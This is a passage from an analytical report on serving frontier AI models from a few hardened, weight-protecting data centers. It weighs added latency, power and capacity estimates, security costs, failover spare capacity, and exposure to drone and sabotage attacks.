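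*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured faster agents built on Gemini 3 Flash. The agents' longest coding tasks averaged 36.9 calls in 95 seconds, or 2.6 seconds per call.

| Pace of the agent | Time per call | Time for 200 calls | Increase from 40 s of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, with tools | 29 s | 98 minutes | 0.7% |
| Typical Codex call, model time only | 6.6 s | 22 minutes | 3% |
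| Longest coding tasks in Choi and colleagues' tests | 2.6 s | 8.6 minutes | 8% |

The percentage stays the same however long the agent runs, because the delay and the total time both grow with the number of calls. Someone who leaves an agent working for an hour and a half would not care about an extra 40 seconds, but someone watching a fast agent might notice the 8% delay.

The share of an agent's time taken by the model varies between studies. It was 60% to almost 100% in *JS$^2$* (2026) and 71% to 98% in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), but only 40% to 45% in *AgentCgroup* (2026), which also counted the time needed to set up the agent's software. Tools and setup take the same time wherever the model is, so distance slows agents that rely heavily on them proportionally less.

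Distance would matter more with faster models. Yu and Nathan describe a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that generates about 1,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 214 tokens take 0.2 seconds, no longer than the trip. If a developer served such a model from Virginia, users in Sydney would lose much of the benefit of its speed.

Agents can also make fewer round trips by requesting more tools per call. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' sessions requested only 1.2 on average. An agent that asked for four files at once instead of one at a time would save three round trips. Alternatively, the developer could run the tools on ordinary servers next to the hardened site, so that only the user's request and the final result cross the ocean. Users would then have to store their code or documents on those servers.

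### What can stay near the user

Most of the software around a model doesn't need its weights, so a developer can keep it in ordinary data centers close to users.

Connection handling probably saves the most time. A new encrypted connection typically needs one round trip to open, another to agree on encryption keys, and a third to carry the question and the start of the answer. From Singapore to Virginia, the three trips take about 0.67 seconds. A new connection also starts slowly, sending about 15 kilobytes, waiting for confirmation and then roughly doubling the amount, so a 200-kilobyte prompt needs about three more round trips. A relay in Singapore can complete the opening steps with the user in a few milliseconds and forward the request over a connection to Virginia that is already open and running at full speed.

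OpenAI's voice service already has relays around the world. Zhang and McDonald explain that a relay reads just enough of each packet to find its destination and forwards it without decrypting the audio. This gets the packet off the public internet sooner, which reduces losses and irregular delays, but it can't shorten the distance to the chips. The relays also have to be close to users. Xia and colleagues warn that sending every request through one central router can add nearly as much delay as prefill and may make requests cross between regions twice.

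Over an open connection, OpenAI also lets an agent send only its new input at each turn, plus a reference to the previous response. The typical call in Zhu and colleagues' sessions had 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones, so the agent would send a few kilobytes instead of roughly half a megabyte. Yu and Nathan report that agents ran up to 40% faster after OpenAI introduced these connections, mainly because its servers stopped reprocessing the whole history at every call. This gain is much larger than the slowdowns from distance in the table.

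Servers near the user can also store uploaded files, application pages and answers to common questions, but the cache of prefill results has to stay with the chips. Without it, by Epoch AI's curve, GPT-6 Astra would need about 2.6 seconds to read 119,000 tokens again, nearly 12 times the round trip to Singapore. A follow-up question should therefore go to the site that already has the conversation cached, even if another is closer.

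Smaller models can handle the most urgent replies. In a voice call, a small local model could detect that the user has finished speaking, stop the assistant when the user interrupts, and say a few opening words while the frontier model prepares the rest of the reply. It could also suggest code as a programmer types, where even a 200-millisecond delay is annoying. These replies would be weaker than the frontier model's, so the developer has to choose tasks where speed matters more than quality.

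Martin and Dogar tested another way to divide the work. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. They moved more than half of the draft model's work to another data center on the US East Coast. Answers came slightly faster than with ordinary speculative decoding, but the advantage faded as the distance grew. The method saves computing at the main site, but the large model must still check every token, so it doesn't remove the network delay for distant users.

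### Delays from security checks

Protecting the weights can slow the service more than distance does. Developers already run safety checks on requests, and Yu and Nathan list faster classifiers among the changes that cut OpenAI's time to first token by close to 45%. A hardened site would also check outgoing answers for hidden data.

The delay depends mostly on whether the site holds back the answer while checking it. In the chat example, holding back all 500 tokens would delay the first word from 2.5 seconds to more than 10, which adds about 35 times the delay from distance. Releasing the answer in checked pieces of 20 tokens would add only about 0.3 seconds plus the time for the check.

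It could also send the answer immediately and check it afterwards. This is a sensible choice against theft of the weights, because a 500-token answer carries only about a kilobyte, so a thief would need around a billion answers to move a terabyte. The same reasoning doesn't apply to small secrets such as encryption keys, which could fit in a single answer.

Agents lose little time when a site holds back unfinished output, since a tool can't act on half a command. But the check itself delays every call. If each check took half a second, 200 calls would add 100 seconds, more than twice the delay from distance.

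Other protections add different amounts of delay. A data diode adds almost no travel time, although the sender gets no confirmation and may have to send extra data in case some is lost. A gateway that released text every 100 milliseconds, to stop a thief from hiding signals in the timing, would add 50 milliseconds on average, which matters mainly for voice. Having the model rewrite its answers more concisely, so that less data leaves the site, would add much more delay, because the model has to finish the original before starting the rewrite. Comer and Young's delay-tolerant design would be too slow for live chat or voice, even for nearby users.

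## Would a few sites have enough capacity, and what would they cost?

Distance adds only a fraction of a second for most users, but a few sites would also need enough chips to serve everyone. In late 2026, a leading developer probably uses about 2.5 gigawatts for serving, and the largest AI campus now running has about one gigawatt. Three sites of that size would be enough, but the developer would need exclusive use of the three largest campuses in the world.

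### How much power does serving take?

Developers don't publish their serving capacity, so an estimate has to start from their total power. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and one of its internal memos estimated Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each company by the end of 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post relaying The Information's reporting, reports figures for Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028.

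Five may be too high for Anthropic. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, said earlier in the year that reaching it would be "really tough". Spending provides a rough check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $14 billion per gigawatt per year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's stock market prospectus that compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI's rate, that would pay for:

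$5.6 billion × 4 quarters ÷ $14 billion per gigawatt-year = 1.6 GW

Anthropic may pay less per gigawatt than OpenAI because many of its chips are cheaper. But it would have had to roughly triple its capacity in half a year to reach five gigawatts.

Only part of this power is used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Anthropic spent more on research than on serving that year. Serving's share may have grown since then, although Brookings cites conflicting studies on whether the industry is shifting toward inference. If serving uses half of 5 gigawatts, it needs 2.5 gigawatts, and the plausible range is 2 gigawatts (40% of 5) to 3.6 gigawatts (60% of 6).

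Epoch AI's documentation allows 2,090 watts for each NVIDIA GB200, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and 871 watts for each Amazon Trainium2. So 2.5 gigawatts could run about 1.2 million GB200s or 2.9 million Trainium2s. At 72 chips per copy of the model, the GB200s would hold about 16,600 copies.

### Dividing by the largest campus

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to computing equipment at each site. In November 2026 the largest sites were the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 megawatts), SpaceX's Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824). The largest site expected by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts.

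The minimum number of sites is the serving power divided by the power of the largest site, rounded up. The table assumes that serving takes half of the developer's power in both years and that the strongest model takes a fifth of the serving power.

| | Late 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's total power | 5 GW | 15 GW |
| Power for serving | 2.5 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Largest single campus | 1.04 GW | 2.26 GW |
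| Fewest sites for all models | 3 | 4 |
| Fewest sites for the strongest model only | 1 | 1 |

These minimums leave no spare capacity if a site fails, and they assume every chip on each campus is used for serving. If research and training used half of each campus, the developer would need five sites now and seven in 2028. The estimates of campus size are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Over that range alone, today's minimum would vary from two sites to four.

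Larger campuses won't necessarily reduce the number of sites a developer needs. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024, which amounts to growing about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in each of the last two years. If both rates continue, the largest campus will hold a shrinking share of a leading developer's chips.

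A much bigger site could change this. In August, OpenAI leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At full size, the campus could handle all of the serving in the 2028 example. It isn't among the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list, which includes projects only once construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion.

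Concentrating only the strongest model is much easier. If that model uses a fifth of serving power, it needs 0.5 gigawatts, about half of New Carlisle's capacity. At two-fifths, it would almost fill the campus. The developer can partly control this share by raising the model's price or limiting its use. When a stronger model arrives, the developer can move the old one to ordinary sites if it accepts a greater risk that the old model will be stolen. Otherwise, it needs hardened space for both.

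### What a developer gains by pooling its chips

Each replica processes many requests together in a batch. At each decode step, the chips read the weights from memory once and use them for every request in the batch, so a fuller batch makes each answer cheaper. Spreading a rarely used model over many sites leaves its batches nearly empty. Suppose a restricted model has 1,000 requests in progress at a time, and each site needs at least one group of 56 chips like the one in the *ISER-MoE* experiment, which could handle 2,626 at a time. Fifty sites would need 2,800 chips, three would need 168, and one would need 56.

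A popular model gains far less from using fewer sites. With a million requests at a time, each of 50 sites would receive 20,000, enough to fill 7.6 such groups. Rounding up to eight wastes about 5% of the chips, and moving to three sites would eliminate nearly all of that waste.

Pooling requests at fewer sites also reduces the spare capacity needed for random variation in demand. If requests arrive independently, a site that handles an average of N requests at a time needs capacity for about 3√N more to almost never run short. That is 2.1% extra at each of 50 sites and 0.5% at each of three. Surges that affect every site at once, such as those after a product release, require the same spare capacity however many sites there are.

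Sharing chips across time zones offers a larger saving. Suppose three equal regions are eight hours apart, and demand in each rises and falls smoothly, peaking at 50% above its average. If each region serves only its own users, the three together need enough chips for 4.5 times one region's average demand. If they share chips, the peaks and troughs cancel and they need enough for only 3 times, a third less. Real demand is less regular, so the actual saving would differ. A developer with 50 sites can also get this saving by sending requests abroad at busy times, as global endpoints already allow, and can use idle chips for research at night. Closing sites therefore adds little to the saving, which comes from being able to send requests to any region.

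### What it gives up

AI developers seldom own their chips, so they can't simply move them to the best campus. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of the compute they used.

A developer that wants to keep using all its types of chips needs at least one hardened site for each company that hosts them, unless those companies agree to share a site. Anthropic announced in April that its contract with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly one gigawatt of Trainium chips due by the end of 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that a separate agreement with Google and Broadcom should deliver about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Forlini also lists NVIDIA chips from SpaceX, and says Anthropic's software can assign work to AMD chips. OpenAI is diversifying too. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina,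 2026) describes an agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years.

However, part of Anthropic's fleet is already concentrated. According to Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle had more than 600 of the company's roughly 1,400 megawatts at the end of 2025, or over 40%. Hardening that campus would be far less disruptive than gathering the rest of the fleet at a few sites.

However, developers have recently been moving toward smaller sites. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because gigawatt projects were running late. A developer would need 100 sites of 25 megawatts to reach 2.5 gigawatts.

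Local power supply is the main reason large sites take so long. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and that some counties have suspended new data centers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May. SemiAnalysis disputes that everything is late and says it correctly predicted that many sites would open on time, but it also found one that had slipped to 2029 for lack of a gas pipeline. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the fastest of the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

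Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas generation planned for this purpose. Anthropic paid $3.4 billion to take over another firm's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas turbines, which let it skip a six-year waiting list (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, which is small compared with the cost of the chips those turbines can power. For a developer with this much money, the main obstacle to getting enough power is the time it takes.

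### When do fewer sites save money?

Suppose a developer wants to protect all 2.5 gigawatts of its serving capacity to a high standard. Some of the cost comes with each site, whatever its size, and some grows with capacity:

security cost = (number of sites × fixed cost per site) + (gigawatts × security cost per gigawatt)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that construction costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings, land, labor, and electrical and mechanical equipment. No comparable figures exist for hardening a site of this size, so the security inputs below are assumptions.

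| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | 2.5 GW | Estimate above |
| Computing hardware | $30 billion per GW | Epoch AI |
| Buildings and equipment | $14 billion per GW | Epoch AI |
| Secure construction | 20% on top of buildings and equipment, or $2.8 billion per GW | Assumed |
| Perimeter, entrances and boundary hardware | $100 million per site | Assumed |
| Guarding, vetting and monitoring | $50 million per site per year | Assumed |
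| Period | 5 years | Assumed |

The $50 million would pay for 200 people at $250,000 each. Staffing twenty guard posts around the clock would take 84 of them, and keeping two cleared employees on duty at all times, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would take about eight more. The rest would vet staff, escort visitors and watch for intrusions. Over five years, the fixed cost comes to $350 million per site.

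The 20% for secure construction could be far off. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified information. They say which of these rules apply depends on whether a site must prevent only theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and theft of research secrets. A site that only serves finished models could therefore cost less to build than one that also houses researchers.

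With these inputs, the five-year security cost is $24.5 billion for 50 sites, $10.5 billion for ten and $8.1 billion for three. Going from 50 sites to three saves about $16.5 billion, and $14 billion of that comes from going from 50 to ten. Secure construction costs $7 billion in every case.

The saving can disappear if the developer has to replace buildings it already uses. If the 50 sites are equal in size, closing 47 means finding room for 2.35 gigawatts elsewhere. At $14 billion per gigawatt, that costs $33 billion, twice the saving, even if the developer can move every chip and use it again. The result depends heavily on the fixed cost:

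| Fixed cost per site over five years | Saving from 50 sites to 3 | New building that would use up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.4 billion | 0.17 GW |
| $350 million | $16.5 billion | 1.2 GW |
| $1 billion | $47 billion | 3.4 GW |

If protecting a site costs $1 billion regardless of size, the developer should close sites even though it has to rebuild. If it costs $50 million, the developer should harden its existing buildings, if that is possible. Comer and Young doubted that adding controls to a general-purpose data center would achieve much, which suggests the bottom row is closer to the truth for SL5 and the top row for lower levels.

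Using fewer sites makes much clearer financial sense for new capacity, which the developer has to build anyway. On the forecasts above, two-thirds of Anthropic's 2028 fleet did not exist in late 2026. But contracts already cover much of the growth. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that by June 30 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Changing the design of an unfinished building is cheaper than abandoning a finished one, so these leases are the natural place to add security requirements.

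Leaving existing sites would be expensive under many of the contracts. Forlini reports commitments of up to 20 years, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they bind Anthropic even if its customers leave. But according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or terminable.

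Another tenant would probably take over an abandoned site, since Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026. A better option is that the developer could keep the site and run only weaker models there. Moving models between buildings costs far less than replacing the buildings, which is a strong reason to begin with the strongest model.

### Repairs, updates and lost sales

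Strict security also makes a site less productive because it slows repairs. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year. A replica of 72 chips would average 3.6 failures a year. If each repair takes two days, the replica is out of service for about a week a year. If escorting technicians and inspecting every spare part extends each repair to two weeks, it is out for about 50 days. The developer can avoid most of this downtime by keeping tested spares in the secure area and having replicas switch to them automatically. Spares equal to 2% of the computing hardware would cost $1.5 billion for 2.5 gigawatts.

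Security review would delay software updates that improve efficiency. In NVIDIA's test, running prefill and decode on separate chips raised output by about 10%. If half of Anthropic's second-quarter compute bill went to serving, serving cost about $31 million a day. Delaying a 10% improvement for 30 days of review would then waste about $93 million. Delaying a fix for a fault could cost more, because the site might have to stop serving until the review is finished.

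RAND's experts disagreed about the outbound limits and very short access lists. These measures interfere most with researchers, who need to inspect models, change them and move large files. They interfere much less at a site that only runs finished models, which is one reason to keep serving separate from research.

The largest cost is probably lost sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip shortage had forced the company to turn away 10% of its business, it would have lost about $1.7 billion that quarter. Anthropic already pays heavily to avoid shortages. Cape Fear Advisors reports that it spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on costlier short-term compute to cover demand beyond its long-term capacity.

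Parekh estimates that opening Anthropic's new capacity a month early is worth $1.3 billion. At that rate, a six-month delay for hardening would cost the developer $7.8 billion, almost as much as securing three sites for five years. A developer can reduce this loss by opening an ordinary section of the campus for weaker models while builders finish the protected section.

### Who would pay?

The host would usually pay for hardening first and recover the cost through higher rent, and the developer would pass on what it could to its customers. Anthropic, for example, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because other companies finance and own the sites it uses. A host may hesitate to build expensive protections that only one tenant wants, unless that tenant signs a long lease.

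Anthropic is gaining more influence over its sites. Forlini describes a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners obtain the land and power and manage the data centers while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The company expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent under five-year leases. As the main tenant, it could specify guards, walls and network boundaries before construction, which is harder in a shared cloud region.

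Some customers, especially governments and banks, might pay extra for better security. IAPS suggests that a recognized standard would help companies recover the cost by letting them prove their security to customers, investors and insurers. But IAPS shares Nevo's doubt that companies will spend enough on their own, which is an argument for public money. *Securing the Stack* estimates that the United States needs at least $2 billion more for cyber and physical defenses at AI data centers by 2030. That is about a quarter of the $8.1 billion modeled here for three sites, probably because the paper focuses on a federal baseline for the whole industry rather than defense against attacks by the most capable states.

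### Would a developer acting alone fall behind?

Developers worry about losing ground to rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic rules out slowing down unless the whole industry does, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. OpenAI has told investors that its larger supply of compute gives it an advantage over Anthropic. Customers do switch providers. Quartz reports that Anthropic's share of US enterprise AI spending rose to 40% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

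The cost of security alone would not delay a developer much. Building 2.5 gigawatts of capacity costs $110 billion, so $8.1 billion of security adds about 7%. If the developer bought that much less compute to pay for it, and its compute otherwise grew fourfold a year, it would be about 19 days behind. Anthropic could also afford the expense, since it has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

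A delay in capacity would do much more harm. At the same growth rate, a developer whose new sites all opened six months late would have half the compute of an otherwise equal rival. It could lose customers and would have fewer chips for research on its next model. A developer acting alone would therefore take a big risk by moving its whole service at once. It would be at much less of a disadvantage if it hardened one new campus for its strongest model while the rest of its fleet kept growing. A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove most of the remaining disadvantage, at least among companies subject to the same government.

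## What happens when one of a few sites fails or is attacked?

If a developer served its strongest model from a single hardened campus, a power or cooling failure there would take the model offline for everyone. With several sites, the developer can move users to the working sites (failover). Those sites need enough spare chips for the extra work, and a developer with fewer sites needs more spare chips.

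### How failover works

If a hardened site in Ohio stops responding, routers outside the site get no reply to their regular test messages and direct new requests to the other sites. Every site already holds the weights, so nobody has to move them. Users whose answers were cut off have to ask again.

Moving users to the other sites temporarily creates more work than the failed site was doing. The failed site's cache of earlier conversations is gone, so the other sites must process those conversations from the beginning. For the typical coding-agent call described earlier, that means processing about 137 times as many tokens as usual. The developer may have to readmit users gradually to avoid overloading the remaining sites.

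After the surge, the survivors still have to carry the failed site's normal load. If n equal sites share the work and one fails at full load, each of the others must be able to handle 1/(n − 1) of the total instead of 1/n. So:

spare capacity needed = n ÷ (n − 1) − 1 = 1 ÷ (n − 1)

To survive k failures at once, the developer needs k ÷ (n − k).

| Sites | Spare capacity to survive losing one | Spare capacity to survive losing two |
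|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Impossible |
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |

The last column matters even if two sites rarely break down together, because one may fail while another is closed for maintenance.

Keeping spare capacity also raises the minimum number of sites. Three of the largest existing campuses could barely supply the 2.5 gigawatts that a leading developer probably uses for serving. If one failed, the other two would each need 1.25 gigawatts to carry the full load, but the largest AI campus has about 1.04. The developer would therefore need four sites of about 0.83 gigawatts each.

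When a site fails, a developer with an ordinary fleet can try to rent more chips. A developer that relies on hardened sites would have to put its weights in a less protected building to do this, so it needs spare chips in hardened sites beforehand. Chips might not be available to rent anyway. The head of an Amazon partner company told Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that "people don't realize how scarce" AI inference capacity is.

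Sharing chips across time zones doesn't provide free spares either. In the earlier example of three regions eight hours apart, pooling let the developer use a third fewer chips. If it keeps those chips as spares, it has exactly the 50% extra capacity that three sites need, but it gives up the savings.

### Doing less during an outage

Spare chips can do work that can wait, such as processing batches of documents overnight, and the developer can stop that work when a site fails. With n sites, the developer needs no extra chips if at least 1/n of the normal load can wait. That share is a third with three sites and a fifth with five.

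The developer can also send some users to a smaller model. If the smaller model needs a tenth as much computing per answer, a developer that loses one of three sites can still answer everyone by moving 37% of requests to it. The smaller model could also run at ordinary sites, if stealing it would do little harm. Users would get weaker answers for a few hours, which is acceptable for most chat but could be dangerous for an agent partway through a delicate task.

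### Why more sites don't prevent every outage

Power cuts, cooling faults, fires and severed cables usually affect one site. Having more sites limits the damage from these failures, as long as the sites don't depend on the same power grid or cable route. Weather can affect several sites at once if they are close together. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 79% of 97 US data center markets face acute risks from floods, wind, wildfire or similar hazards.

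Other failures come from something all the sites share, such as a faulty software update, a login system or the naming system that computers use to find one another. Extra sites don't help if they all have the same fault. Anthropic's 2025 routing error also came from software.

Amazon's cloud had a much larger software failure on October 19 and 20, 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. One program regularly draws up lists of the database's network addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centers in Northern Virginia, put the lists into effect. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists, then deleted that old list while it was in use. This left the database with no working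 address, and the automatic system couldn't repair the mistake.

Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the outage lasted about 14.5 hours. During the first part, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many that its attempts expired before finishing, and it kept adding new attempts to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming work and restarted some machines. Later, an automatic failover system wrongly classified healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers turned the failover system off.

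The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down. Most of the technical trouble was in one region, but some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to Amazon's management console. For about an hour and a half, customers with a common type of account couldn't run queries on one Amazon data service in any region.

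Running three copies of the program in separate places did not prevent the outage, since all three had the same flaw. Independence between regions helped more, and a developer with a few hardened sites could get similar protection by giving each site its own control system. The draft SL5 standard already forbids direct network links between enclaves, which would make it harder for a bad command to spread between them.

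Hardened sites might also avoid some of Amazon's trouble because they change less. Servers that were already running in Virginia kept working, but customers struggled to start new ones, which a site that keeps the same replicas loaded for weeks rarely needs to do. But its users still log in through ordinary servers outside, so a login fault could lock everyone out even while every hardened site was working.

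Installing updates at one site at a time also limits shared failures. A developer with 50 sites can try an update on 2% of its traffic, while one with three sites has to expose a third, unless it has divided the sites into enclaves that it can update separately. Automatic failover needs a similar limit, because a false alarm that takes one of three sites out of service removes a third of the capacity. After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one of its traffic-distributing systems can remove in this way.

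### Attacks on data centers in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that firefighting caused water damage. Amazon had designed its Emirates region to survive the loss of one of its three zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, but the strikes disabled two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of one another so that data moves between them quickly, but this also puts them within reach of the same attack.

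Six months later, Amazon said it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain or one in the Emirates (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Most customers in the Emirates had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Two days after the attack, Chan described the disruption as local and limited, but *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) found widespread regional and global effects because several sites were damaged at once.

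A model service would lose less data than some of these customers did, because each surviving site has a complete copy of the weights. Replacing the destroyed chips would be much harder.

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three main data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company that develops its own AI models, and one each belonging to the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. The Yandex strikes disrupted daily life in Russia and other countries where the company operates, and repairs will reportedly take months, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis,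 Shopping, And Business*. They also derailed AI research, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

*The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by October 17.

The spare-capacity formula assumes that failures are mostly independent, but an attacker can choose to hit several sites at once. A developer with three sites and enough spare chips to lose one would have no service after an attack like the one on Yandex. With five sites and enough spare chips to lose one, it could still serve half its normal load after losing three. With ten sites it could serve 78%, and with fifty, 96%. Spreading chips across many sites therefore protects much better against destruction, although each additional site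 gives a thief another place to steal the weights.

### Are a few sites easier to defend?

A large campus is easy to find, and Chan notes that guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles. RAND's security levels concern theft, so a site could meet a very high level and still be easy to bomb.

A government could defend a few sites far more heavily than it could defend fifty. It might station anti-drone equipment at three campuses, reinforce their roofs and bury their cables. A developer can also choose sites far from hostile borders. Indiana is far from the drones that reached the Gulf, although distance doesn't stop an attacker who is already in the country.

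A local attacker may not need to enter the data center. In Arizona, a grand jury indicted a man over an explosion and fire at an electrical substation in June 2026. Authorities say he tried to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker (Corrado, 2026, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*). The substation reportedly supplies a nearby data center (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). The American Security Project says protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outside equipment at data centers. It considers Americans more likely than foreign states to carry out physical attacks on US sites.

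A hardened site therefore needs more than one power connection, with protected generators and cooling water as backup. Larger data centers use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to American Security Project, which also says that small utilities with few IT staff supply most of the major clusters. Hackers also threaten these utilities. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency reported that China had kept access to American energy, water and communications networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. If a developer had three known sites, such an attacker could focus on the few utilities that supply them. The developer could reduce that risk by generating its own power and storing water, or by helping the utilities improve their security, which would be much harder to arrange around fifty sites.

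### Should the model stay secret or stay online?

An emergency can force a site's operators to choose between protecting the weights and keeping the service running. Suppose a fire disables the locks and cameras in a hall full of working replicas. Firefighters need to enter, but a thief might have started the fire to gain access. The operators can erase the encryption keys and shut down the hall, or leave the replicas running while people without clearance walk through.

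RAND puts secrecy above availability at SL5, even during an outage. This fits the report's purpose, which is to prevent theft. RAND acknowledges that availability matters but leaves protecting it outside the report's scope. There is a good argument for this order, since a developer can't recover stolen weights the way it can restore service after an outage.

For some users, though, an outage can do permanent harm. ARI reports that the US military has used AI tools for real-time targeting in Iran, and that energy companies use AI to detect unusual events on the grid. American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses of AI, where the system's output is the main basis for an important decision. It calls for "continuity of compute" and describes a fully fault-tolerant data center as one with duplicate power, cooling and AI hardware, with further sites on standby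 for the most extreme threats. American Security Project would presumably object to a site that shut itself down whenever a lock failed.

RAND recommends its 2026 design for secure inference sites partly for emergency response, where a missing answer can lead to deaths. Yet Comer and Young expect users of their related design to accept delays and periods without service. An emergency agency could use such a site for planning, but would be unwise to depend on it during a disaster without a backup.

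A sensible compromise is to put secrecy first for the strongest model and give critical users a fallback. A hospital could keep a weaker model on its own machines, and a utility could train its staff to work without AI. The developer could also reserve its remaining capacity for these users during an outage. AWS did something similar in Virginia when it slowed background tasks to leave room for tasks that needed an immediate response.

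Critical users could also arrange to switch to a rival developer's model. This protects them against a failure at one company, including a software fault that affects all its sites. The arrangement works less well if everyone switches at once, because the rival would need spare chips too. ARI points out that only a handful of companies make the models that other industries depend on.

### How many sites are enough?

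Suppose each site is down for 0.5% of the year and sites fail independently. A service with one site would be down for 44 hours a year, and a service with two sites, each able to carry the full load, for only about 13 minutes. A third site would cut this to four seconds. But a single failure that took down every site for as long as Amazon's would add 14.5 hours in each case, so after the second site the developer would gain more from preventing shared failures than from adding more sites.

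Losing some sites is less serious when a developer has more of them. If a developer with enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one site loses two, it can still carry half its load with three sites, two-thirds with four, three-quarters with five and 89% with ten. Adding sites also reduces the spare capacity needed to cover one loss, but by less each time. Going from two sites to three cuts it by 50 percentage points as a share of total load, from four to five by about eight, and from ten to eleven by about one.

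Four or five sites therefore seem enough for most services, if they are far apart and have separate power supplies and control systems. Three would handle ordinary breakdowns but leave little margin when one is closed for maintenance. In the earlier model, going from three sites to five would raise the yearly chance of theft by only about 0.2 percentage points if each site's risk is 0.1%, or by almost two points if it is 1%.

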